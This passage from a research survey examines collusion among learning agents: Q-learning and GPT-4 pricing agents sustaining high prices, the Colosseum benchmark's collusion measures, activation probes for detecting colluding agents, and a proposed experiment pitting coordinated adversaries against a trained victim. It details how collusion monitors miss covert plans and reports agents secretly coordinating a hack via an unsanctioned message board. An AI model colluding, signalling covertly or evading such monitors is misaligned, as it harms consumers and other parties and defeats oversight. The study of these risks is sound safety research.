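where $\mathcal{E}$ is a fixed pool of opponents, $u(o,\pi)$ is what opponent $o$ earns against the agent, and $u_{\text{fair}}$ is a benchmark for fair play. True exploitability would replace the pool with a best response to the finished policy. Each pool has only one or two scripted players. In Kuhn poker, one approximates an equilibrium and the other always bets, so a score of zero doesn't show that the model has reached an equilibrium, as the researchers suggest. Kuhn poker is small enough to calculate the best response exactly. In the larger games, a researcher could freeze the trained model and train a new adversary against it, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

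## Whether learning agents collude without being told to

People designed the Southampton passwords, and Goodman's learners split their winnings, so in both cases somebody had already put the colluders on the same side. If collusion requires such an arrangement, the main threat to a victim is an attacker who owns several of its opponents. But ordinary training could produce a coalition that nobody planned if agents that each pursue their own reward also learn to collude. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from economics and concerns sellers who repeatedly set prices in the same market.

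### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning programs sell similar products to simulated buyers. In each period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each remembers only the two prices from the period before, which makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, a seller updates its estimate of how good that choice is:

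$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the seller has just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and $\delta=0.95$ is the weight on the next period. The sellers start by picking prices at random and do so less often over time. They can't send messages, know nothing about the market beforehand, and are each rewarded only with their own profit.

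Each unit costs 1 to make. A seller charging $p_i$ sells

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1},$$

where the 1 in the denominator represents buyers who buy from neither. If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92.

Calvano and colleagues place the sellers' average profit $\bar\pi$ on a scale from competition to monopoly:

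$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}.$$

With profits multiplied by 100, each seller earns $\pi^N=22.29$ a period at the competitive price and $\pi^M=33.75$ at the monopoly price. If two sellers settle at a profit of 32 each, their index is (32 − 22.29)/(33.75 − 22.29) = 9.71/11.46, or about 0.85.

Calvano and colleagues found the same average over 1,000 sessions in their main setting. The index stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across the 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate they tried. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, although the programs in the larger markets also had far more situations to learn about in the same amount of exploration.

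### The forced price cut

A high index alone doesn't explain why neither seller undercuts the other. When both charge 1.92, a seller that drops to 1.66 for one period earns about 41 instead of 33.75, while its rival's profit falls to about 20. A seller that understood the market would forgo this gain only if it expected to lose more later. If one cut led to competitive pricing forever, the seller that made it would lose 11.46 in every later period, so cutting would be profitable only if $\delta$ were below about 0.4.

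To see whether the programs had learned anything like this, the researchers waited until both sellers' behaviour was stable and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its price too, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both then gradually raised their prices, in most cases returning to their original levels after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically reduced the discounted profits of the seller that made it by 3% to 4%.

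After a small forced price cut, the cheating seller lowered its price further as soon as it regained control, even though its rival had not yet retaliated. This makes sense if the seller had learned that a price war follows a cut. A system that simply drifted back to its earlier price would be unlikely to move further away first.

These punishments are milder than the permanent defection in the simplest version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent punishment. They point out that under it, programs that experiment at random would eventually set off a price war by accident and never recover, so the programs need a way to resume cooperation.

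### Strategy or poor learning?

Sellers can also charge too much because they have learned badly. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning firms restricted output, which raises prices, even when the firms had no memory and cared only about the current period. Such firms can't punish anyone, so Calvano and colleagues doubt that this result was collusion. They tested their own sellers in a similar way. Without memory, the index was only slightly above the level produced by rounding to the 15 available prices, which can be as much as 0.12. When they lowered $\delta$ to 0.35, the index dropped from above 0.8 to 0.16. It rose slightly as $\delta$ fell further, which theory does not predict, and they attribute this to a side effect on the speed of learning.

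Calvano and colleagues also calculated each seller's exact best response to its rival's final policy, which is possible because the game is small. In about half the sessions in the main setting, both sellers were playing a best response along the path they followed. On average, a seller could have gained only 0.2% by switching to its best response. They conclude that a rival can do very little to exploit a trained seller. But this calculation measures what the rival could gain, and in a game that isn't zero-sum, a rival may be able to reduce the seller's profit by much more than it gains. They also leave open whether a rival could exploit a seller that is still learning.

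The dispute continued over how the programs explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes analysed *asynchronous* pricing algorithms, which update only the value of the price they have just charged. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) replies that those algorithms explored mechanically, and that asynchronous algorithms which explore at random do learn collusive strategies. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that learning programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design, and examines how the rate and type of exploration separate these cases from real collusion. The critics are therefore right that a high price is weak evidence of collusion, but the results from the forced price cut and the memoryless sellers are good evidence that the programs in the 2020 experiment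 had learned to retaliate.

A more practical objection is that learning takes a long time. With middling settings, the sellers needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, which would be several years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Profits started to rise much earlier, though, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what a seller had learned was specific to its old rival. Goodman's masters and servants coordinated with strangers much more easily. The newly paired sellers then recovered most of the drop in less than a tenth of the original training time.

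Calvano and colleagues also recognise that coordination may be easier between programs of the same type. Giving one seller much lower costs than the other reduced the index only to 0.71, but both sellers were still Q-learners. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Hansen, Misra and Pai as showing similar results for another classic learning algorithm. It also cites work by Banchio and Skrzypacz in which Q-learning bidders kept their bids low in auctions. The high prices or low bids in these studies still need a test like the forced cut before they count as evidence of a learned strategy.

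### Language models as sellers

A language model avoids the long training period because its developer has already trained it. Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 periods at a time. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. In each period, the model received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, along with notes it had written in the previous period. Each copy set prices for a different firm and could communicate only through those prices. Its instructions did not say that its competitor was a computer program.

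The researchers wrote two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, with 21 runs for each. Under the profit-focused instructions, profits were close to those of a monopoly, and prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. Under the instructions that mentioned undercutting, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, which gives an index of 0.55. When the researchers paired the two kinds of seller, both still priced above the competitive level, but the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more.

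To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues read the sellers' notes. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences were about price wars, but in nearly all of those the seller recommended avoiding one. The researchers then restarted the runs from an early period, replaced a seller's plan with one of these sentences, and let the seller choose its price again. Sentences about price wars raised prices by an average of 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both changes also erased the rest of the seller's notes, but the erasure alone can't explain effects in opposite directions. The written plans therefore influence the price, but a shift of four cents is small when even the less collusive sellers charged about 22 cents more than the competitive price.

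The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. Fish and colleagues estimated how far a seller's price follows its rival's price from the previous period. Under the profit-focused instructions, a rival's cut of 26 cents would lower the other seller's price by less than three cents in the next period. Under the other instructions, the effect was about a fifth as large. A response that small would not make undercutting unprofitable. The estimate averages over ordinary price movements and might miss a stronger reaction to a large cut, so a forced price cut would be a better test. These models may also keep prices high because they predict a price war that their rival would never start.

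### Replications and counter-results

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then two months old, using the profit-focused instructions and 21 runs. The average profit was 27.19, so the index was (27.19 − 22.29)/11.46, or 0.43. This is well above the competitive level but well below GPT-4's result with the same instructions. If both sellers had charged the average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. The lower actual profit suggests that in some runs the sellers' prices were far apart, or were so high or so low that both earned less. Some of the price increase may therefore reflect poor pricing rather than collusion, an objection critics also raised about Q-learning.

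In *Cournot* competition, firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Firms competing this way can also collude by dividing up the market, with each leaving some products to the other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents did this.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed counter-evidence in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason in writing before it answers, in a market much like that of Calvano and colleagues. They instructed each seller to maximise its discounted profit and gave it a value of $\delta$. They ran each combination of sellers ten times, and ended a run once the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

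The third column of the table gives the reported increase over the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, whatever the number of sellers. The last column gives the increase over the equilibrium price that the demand formula implies for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Increase reported | Increase over equilibrium for that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted ($\delta=0$) | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
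| Two patient ($\delta=0.95$) | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Patient model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 8% |
| Patient model and a frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | 2% |
| Patient 32-billion and 14-billion models | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
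| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ as real firms do. The rows with unequal patience and unequal data support this. In a typical run with unequal data, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, while the better-informed seller tried higher prices and then settled at 1.55 to take some of its rival's customers. An agent that doesn't react is hard to collude with and easy to undercut. But a difference in model size had almost no effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

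The claim that extra competitors break up collusion is less well supported. With more sellers, the competitive equilibrium price should fall, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Relative to these prices, four sellers raised prices as much as two did, and three reached the price that a monopolist owning all three firms would choose. The runs with five sellers never settled, but the average of the lowest final prices, 1.51, was still 15% above equilibrium. Coordination became slower and weaker beyond three sellers, as it did with Q-learning, but it did not disappear.

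Keppo and colleagues judge collusion by whether prices converge and how high they are, rather than by whether sellers punish price cuts. They defend this measure by arguing that consumers pay the higher price whatever the reason for it. That is reasonable for a regulator, but someone who wants to know whether the same agents would form a coalition in another game needs to know the strategy behind the prices. They also stop a run after 100 periods of similar prices, which leaves open how long those prices would have lasted.

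A field study of German petrol stations by Assad and others found, according to Keppo and colleagues, that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. This fits the idea that collusion requires both sides to be able to respond to each other, but it doesn't show what the algorithms had learned or what their owners had asked for.

### Instructions, motives and neither

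The tournament and market experiments differ in how much people did to encourage collusion. Southampton's programs were explicitly instructed to collude, while Goodman's learners had only the shared prize as a motive.

The pricing agents were not told to collude and did not share a reward. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls the result that Fish and colleagues investigated "collusive-like outcomes", which leaves open what strategy the agents used. The agents still had a reason to cooperate, because a seller that cares about long-run profit earns more when both sellers keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues varied this incentive, and their sellers charged competitive prices when told that only the current period mattered.

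Fish and colleagues tried something similar by telling GPT-4 that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. The two results are compatible, because a seller needs a $\delta$ of only about 0.4 for collusion to be profitable, and a mild preference for early profit leaves $\delta$ far above that. Few firms would tell a pricing agent to ignore the future altogether, so the motive to collude will usually be present without anyone intending it.

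Instructions against collusion may help, since Keppo and colleagues report that language-model sellers respond to prompts telling them to avoid it. But a developer can't rely on asking a model how it will behave. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, although the same family of models had kept prices high in their experiments.

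### From overcharging buyers to attacking a player

When sellers collude on price, the buyers who pay the higher price are not players in the game. In these experiments a demand formula represents the buyers, so they can't retaliate, bargain with one of the sellers or learn to recognise a cartel. All the sellers can gain at once, so they don't have to agree on which player to collude against.

A seller that stays out of a price cartel usually benefits from it. If two of three sellers in this market hold their prices at 2.00, the third can charge about 1.62 and earn more than 37 a period, compared with 12 when all three compete. In the three-player coin game, by contrast, the outsider loses whatever the pair gains. Sellers could hurt a rival by agreeing on very low prices until it left the market, but none of these experiments gave them that option. Calvano and colleagues let a firm enter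 and leave at random, so the others could not drive it out.

The pricing results show that two agents with separate rewards can learn to cooperate without exchanging messages, and that Q-learners can learn to enforce cooperation by punishing a partner who breaks it. Two opponents could use the same ability against a shared victim if they meet often and can see each other's moves. They would also have to single out the victim and keep it from winning one of them over with a better offer. In the alliance experiments described earlier, two learners with separate rewards often failed to find the best coalition against a fixed third player, which suggests that colluding against a victim is harder than keeping prices high.

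Colluding is easier for agents that can talk to each other. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concerns an incident in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Such messages establish coordination, but collusion also requires a joint gain at another party's expense, and agents may share information because it helps each of them with its own task. Matching behaviour is even weaker evidence of collusion, because Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted sellers also ended up charging nearly the same, competitive price.

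## How collusion could be measured and tested against a trained victim

Economists inferred collusion among pricing agents from their prices, while METR read the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged. A third kind of evidence comes from a model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes internally as it processes text.

Researchers can see from outcomes who gained and who lost, but not whether the winners coordinated. The agents' messages can show that they made a plan, but not that they followed it or that it did any harm. Activations might reveal a plan that no agent put into words, if researchers can work out what a detected pattern represents.

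### How Colosseum defines collusion

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum to compare messages with actions in the same task. They needed tasks with an exact score, so they used *distributed constraint optimization problems*, in which each agent controls some of the choices and the team's score $F_n$ is a sum of smaller scores that each depend on a few choices. The agents talk for several rounds and then act. Because the score depends only on the final choices, researchers can change one agent's choice and recalculate the score without rerunning the conversation.

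There are three tasks. In the first, modelled on the project-management software Jira, each agent represents an engineer and claims at most one piece of work. The team gains points for finishing work, with more for urgent work, and loses points when an engineer lacks the right skills or two engineers claim the same item. In the second, hospital departments schedule patients while another agent distributes supplies. In the third, agents schedule meetings.

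Written out for a coalition $S$, the condition for $\Delta$-collusion introduced earlier is

$$F_n(x^*)-F_n(\tilde{x}_S,\bar{x}_{-S})\ \ge\ \Delta,$$

where $x^*$ is the best joint choice, $\tilde{x}_S$ is what the coalition chose, and $\bar{x}_{-S}$ is a baseline choice for everyone else. Real agents rarely find the best joint choice, so in practice $x^*$ is whatever the same team achieves without collusion.

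This definition covers the damage but not the motive. To describe motive, Nakamura and colleagues treat each agent as if it were maximising

$$(1-\lambda)F_n+\lambda F_c,$$

where $F_c$ is the coalition's hidden objective. A loyal agent has $\lambda=0$, and one that ignores the team has $\lambda=1$. They call collusion *unprompted* if the instructions correspond to $\lambda=0$ but the behaviour looks as if $\lambda$ were higher. Nobody can observe $\lambda$ directly, so they infer it from two measures. One is a score from 0 to 5 given by a language model that reads the conversations and judges how collusive they are. The other is the *coalition advantage*, which depends only on actions.

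### Calculating the coalition advantage

Let $r_i$ be the part of the team's score that agent $i$ earned. The agent's *regret* is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same:

$$\delta_i(x)=\max_{x_i'}\,r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x).$$

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

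Suppose four engineers have each claimed a task, and A and B share a private channel. A earned 9 and could not have done better, so its regret is 0. B earned 6 and could have earned 8, for a regret of 2. C earned 3 instead of a possible 8, and D earned 4 instead of a possible 7, so their regrets are 5 and 3. The average regret is 1 inside the coalition and 4 outside it, which gives a coalition advantage of 3. The team earned 22 in total. If it would have earned 28 without the private channel, the coalition is also $\Delta$-collusive for any $\Delta$ up to 6.

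An advantage of 3 could be luck, since A and B may have had skills that suited the available work. The researchers therefore run the same problem without the private channel and measure how much the advantage changes.

The coin games introduced earlier show when the measure works. In the table, regret compares each move with the best reply to what the other two players showed in that round.

| Game and play | Victim's average payoff | Victim's regret | Average regret of the other two | Coalition advantage |
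|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd man out, three fair coins | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Odd man out, secret shared coin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd man in, three fair coins | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Odd man in, colluders show one head and one tail | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In odd man out, the coalition advantage rises from 0 to 1, exactly the amount the victim loses. In odd man in, the victim loses just as much but the advantage stays at 0, because the victim had no better move. The same could happen in the Jira task if a coalition claimed the most valuable work first and the penalty for duplicates left the others with no better choice. The measure therefore counts only losses that the outsiders could have avoided by acting differently.

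The team's total score doesn't help measure collusion in these games either, because they are zero-sum and the three payoffs always add up to 0. Nakamura and colleagues allow other functions in place of $F_n$, and in a competitive game the natural choice is the victim's payoff.

### Whether talk matched action

The main comparison covered 19 language models, but only six ran in all three tasks. Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel. They described the channel neutrally in one condition and instructed the pair to maximise its joint reward in another.

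With the neutral channel, the coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect, 11 or more would rise by chance about one time in three. With instructions to favour the pair, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. The judge's score rose by a full point or more in two models with the neutral channel and in 15 with the instructions.

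Averaged over all models, the neutral channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It also raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval for that estimate, −0.52 to 1.19, includes zero. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion as mainly a matter of communication. Models whose talk changed more did not tend to change their actions more, and the correlation between the two changes was weakly negative and not statistically significant.

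Even the change in talk may be weaker evidence of collusion than it seems. In the paper's example of an unprompted exchange, one agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary teamwork. One version of the judge's instructions lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so a private channel could raise the score by itself. Three people also rated 36 of the conversations. Their rankings were similar to the judge's on whether collusion had occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but less so on attempts to influence or manipulate others (0.37 and 0.42, respectively).

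The researchers increased the number of random starting points from 10 to 50 for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and found that the neutral channel raised the coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its first result was large, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

Agents also planned to collude and then failed to act on the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running Kimi K2, an open-weight model, gained little even when the researchers let them choose first, and they passed up better choices. Anyone who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm.

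An intervention gives better evidence that the agents' messages affected their actions. In the Jira task, the researchers told pairs of agents to collude, while a monitor read the private channel and reported any plans to the whole team. Over 40 matched runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This shows that exposing the messages changed the outcome, but not whether the reports deterred the pair or warned the others.

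A coalition's power also depended on who was in it. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved the goals they were given, while coalitions of ordinary departments often couldn't. An agent's failure to do harm can therefore reflect a weak position rather than good intentions.

### Agreeing to collude

An explicit agreement seems to be stronger evidence of collusion than an ambiguous conversation. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered players in four-player games either a secret channel or a secret strategic hint to share with a partner. The offer described the tool as unfair to the other players, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

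Accepting the secret channel did not always produce a coalition. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the channel, but only 30% of its attempted alliances formed, mostly because it kept choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused every invitation. Claude also refused tools that were open to all players on equal terms, so its refusals don't show that it objected to unfairness. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the secret channel neutrally, Claude accepted it every time. This is a reason not to rely on a model's refusal, although the neutral description also left out the reason to refuse.

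### Reading activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise something from a network's activations. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committees of four agents that discuss a case and vote between two options. In half the runs, two agents had instructions to push the worse option and a private channel to plan in. The probe gives each agent $i$ a score $s_i=d\cdot z_i$, which measures how far its activations $z_i$ point along the direction $d$ that best separates colluders from honest agents.

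A monitor then has to combine the scores into a verdict on the group. One way is to take the highest score. Another, for two suspected colluders among four agents, is the gap between the top pair and the bottom pair:

$$\frac{s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}}{2}-\frac{s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}}{2},$$

where $s_{[1]}$ is the highest score. Scores of 3, 2, 0.5 and −0.5 give a gap of 2.5. Rose and colleagues tested five such rules and found that none was best everywhere.

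The main measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All four models tested reached 1.00 on new committee cases. On a card game where one agent covertly signals to another, the best rule for each model reached at least 0.99 without retraining.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most colluding runs when few false alarms are allowed. On six other kinds of task, such as code review and news writing, the best rule for one large model caught only 38% of colluding runs when the threshold allowed one false alarm per hundred honest runs.

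Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on unprompted collusion. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a fault in the set-up stopped them from sending enough information to do so properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. Three of the five rules did no better than chance at detecting these rounds, and the best reached 0.73. A language model that read the agents' explanations found open talk of collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that some approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion. If so, some labels are wrong, and the test is weak evidence of how well the probes detect collusion.

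### Three pitfalls

A more basic problem with the near-perfect scores is that every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this with 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. They added a group of *decliners*, agents that received the same instruction plus a note saying they had decided against colluding.

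The published type of probe could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that declined to. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a second probe that counted agents that declined among its honest examples, and a third only on agents that had received identical instructions and chosen whether to collude. They tested both new probes again after deleting the instruction and the private messages from the model's input.

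| What the probe learned to separate | Colluders vs. decliners | The same, with instruction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders from honest agents, as published | 0.46 | Not reported |
| Colluders from honest agents and decliners | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Agents that chose to join from agents that refused | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The second probe's perfect score therefore came mostly from the instruction or the note. Deleting text could also lower a probe's score by giving it unfamiliar input, but the third probe kept more of its accuracy after the same deletion. The activations seem to carry some information about the agent's decision, but it is too weak for a practical alarm. Even an improved version of the third probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one group in a hundred colluded, a monitor checking 10,000 groups at these rates would catch 45 of the 100 colluding groups and raise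 99 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be correct.

A second pitfall is scoring a discussion after its result is known. Mohsin and Rahman counted an attempt as successful if all the colluders voted for their chosen option. A rule that only looked for such votes reached an AUROC of 0.99 on successful attempts, although it had nothing to detect before the vote. Researchers should therefore record a monitor's verdict before the outcome and count failed attempts too.

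The third concerns comparisons with monitors that read text. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. The best monitor of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe may outperform such a monitor because public evidence is lacking, not because the probe is especially good at detecting collusion.

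They also erased the second probe's direction from the colluders' activations during writing, and the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. The direction therefore plays some part in how the model carries out the plan, but adding it to decliners' activations did not make them collude.

### A five-condition experiment

All the colluders in this work were language models, and none of the victims had trained to win the game. The adversary in Go faced a highly trained victim, but it played alone. An experiment could test collusion against a trained victim by freezing the victim and attacking it with opponents that differ only in how much they coordinate. No one appears to have published such a test. The gameplay part of Zeng and Rudzicz's study comes closest. It compares a secret channel and a shared hint with ordinary play, and reports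 lasting score gaps between allies and the other players, but all the players were general-purpose models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Researchers would need a three-player game in which everyone competes. They would train one group of victims by self-play and another against a population of opponents, and then freeze both. The population's training should count towards the second group's computing budget, so that both groups cost the same in total. Each victim would then face five pairs of opponents:

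1. Two honest players, trained in the usual way to win for themselves.
2. One adversary trained against the victim, and one honest player.
3. Two adversaries trained separately, each alongside an honest player, and brought together only for the test.
4. Two adversaries trained jointly to maximise their combined winnings.
5. Two adversaries trained in the same way as the fourth pair, which also see a private random signal in every round.

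In the fourth condition, each adversary should receive its own random signal, unrelated to its partner's. Its network then takes the same kind of input as in the fifth condition, where the only difference is that the partners' signals match. The signals must also carry no information about the game, such as a partner's cards, because access to that information would be a separate advantage.

Conditions two to five should use the same total computation for attack training. Otherwise two adversaries might do better than one because they trained for twice as long. The researchers should save the adversaries at several points in training, since a defence may delay an attack without stopping it, and should tune their training settings only on practice victims. They would then repeat the whole attack on fresh victims, trained from new random starting points, and report those results. Playing the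 finished adversaries against victims they never trained on would show whether they exploit a common weakness or the quirks of one network.

The main measure would be the victim's average payoff. Under a 2023 definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, one set of policies is collusive relative to another if switching to it makes every colluder gain and every victim lose. Rose and colleagues cite this definition but reject it for language models, which may have no consistent preferences. It suits this design because a game with a score avoids that problem. However, the test should not require every colluder to gain, since both adversaries have the same owner.

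### What the coin game predicts

The three-player coin game is a good trial run because the answers are known from theory. The first column of figures assumes a frozen victim that always flips a fair coin. The second gives the lowest average payoff the other two players can force on a victim that knows their probabilities and best-responds, but cannot see any private signal.

| Other two players | Frozen fair-coin victim | Best-responding victim, worst case |
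|---|---|---|
| Two honest players | 0 | 0 |
| One adversary, one honest player | 0 | 0 |
| Two trained separately | Between −1 and 1 | 0 |
| Two trained jointly | −1 | 0 |
| Two trained jointly with a shared signal | −1 | −1 |

The third row is less simple than it looks. If the two adversaries show heads with probabilities $y$ and $z$, the fair-coin victim's average payoff is

$$-(2y-1)(2z-1).$$

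Two adversaries that both happen to favour heads hurt the victim, while one that favours heads and one that favours tails help it. An adversary trained alone has no reason to favour either face, so over many pairs their average effect on the victim should be close to 0, but a single pair that matches by chance could look like a coalition.

Researchers can also swap partners between jointly trained pairs. If the victim's loss disappears, it must depend on how the original partners' policies combine. For example, suppose half of the pairs learn to always show heads and half learn to always show tails. When adversaries from different pairs are mixed at random, they will match half the time, and the victim's average payoff will return from −1 to 0.

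The fourth and fifth conditions look the same because colluders don't need shared randomness against a frozen victim. The shared random signal could still make a good plan easier to learn.

To see what the signal adds, the experiment needs a second stage in which the victim and the adversaries take turns learning, because otherwise the adversaries have no reason to use the signal. At the end, the researchers would freeze the adversaries and train a new victim to respond to them as well as it can. The right-hand column of the table gives the expected results for the coin game.

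Measuring these effects takes few rounds. When everyone flips a fair coin, the victim's payoff averages 0 and its variance is

$$\tfrac14(-2)^2+\tfrac14(0)^2+\tfrac12(1)^2=1.5.$$

After 600 rounds the standard error is $\sqrt{1.5/600}=0.05$, so a loss of 1 a round would be easy to detect. To compare two conditions with a standard error of 0.02 on the difference, each would need about 7,500 rounds.

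Playing more rounds cannot make up for training too few victims. If the true loss varied between separately trained victims with a standard deviation of 0.3, testing ten victims would leave a standard error of about 0.09 in the mean loss, no matter how many rounds each one played. The number of independent training runs will probably limit the experiment more than the number of games.

### Which results would favour each view

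The coin game is useful for checking the method, but it cannot settle the dispute, because even a perfect policy can lose 1 per round to a coalition, which leaves population training nothing to improve. The main test needs a game that rewards skill, such as a small three-player poker game. If the game is small enough, a computer can also calculate how much a perfect victim would lose to a coalition, and only losses beyond that amount count as a weakness in training.

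If any trained agent can be beaten, both kinds of victim should suffer large losses in the second condition, against adversaries that needed much less training than the victims did. Supporters of population training would expect the lone adversary to beat the self-play victims quickly but to need far more training against the population-trained ones, perhaps more than any realistic attacker could manage. If population training caused only a modest delay, both sides could claim the result supports them, so they should agree beforehand on how long a delay counts as protection.

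People who stress coalitions would expect the population-trained victims to withstand one adversary, or two trained separately, but lose to two trained jointly. The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth conditions, which have the same number of adversaries and the same budget. If the separately trained pair did as much damage as the jointly trained pair, the number of adversaries would matter more than their coordination. *CAMA* made a similar comparison within a cooperative team, but without idle or honest players as a baseline.

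If joint training does make the difference, another group of victims could train against a population that includes coalitions. If their losses fell sharply, that would suggest that population training works when the population contains the right opponents. If their losses stayed close to those of a perfect victim, no change to the training could help much, and the remedy would have to be changing the rules or limiting who may play.

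### If the attack fails

A failed attack by colluding agents would not prove that the victim is robust, just as a failed attack by a lone attacker would not. Joint training can also fail for a reason that doesn't apply to a lone attacker, because a plan that needs both partners may earn no reward until both have learned their roles.

Testing the attack on a deliberately weak victim would help show whether a failed attack reflects a sound victim or a poor attack. A coin-game victim that always shows heads should lose 2 a round to two adversaries that always show tails. In the poker game, the researchers could plant a mistake in the victim's play that only a coordinated pair can exploit. If the joint adversaries miss it, their failure against the real victims is very weak evidence that those victims are sound. If they find it, the attack works on at least one kind of weakness, though it could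 still miss subtler ones.

In a small game, the researchers could also calculate the best joint response to the frozen victim. If that response wins no more than a pair could win against a perfect victim, no pair of adversaries can do better in that game. In a larger game this calculation is impossible, and repeated failures by varied, well-funded attackers would show only that this much effort was not enough. Those failures also would not cover adversaries that share their cards, coalitions of three or more, or opponents that play a learning victim repeatedly.
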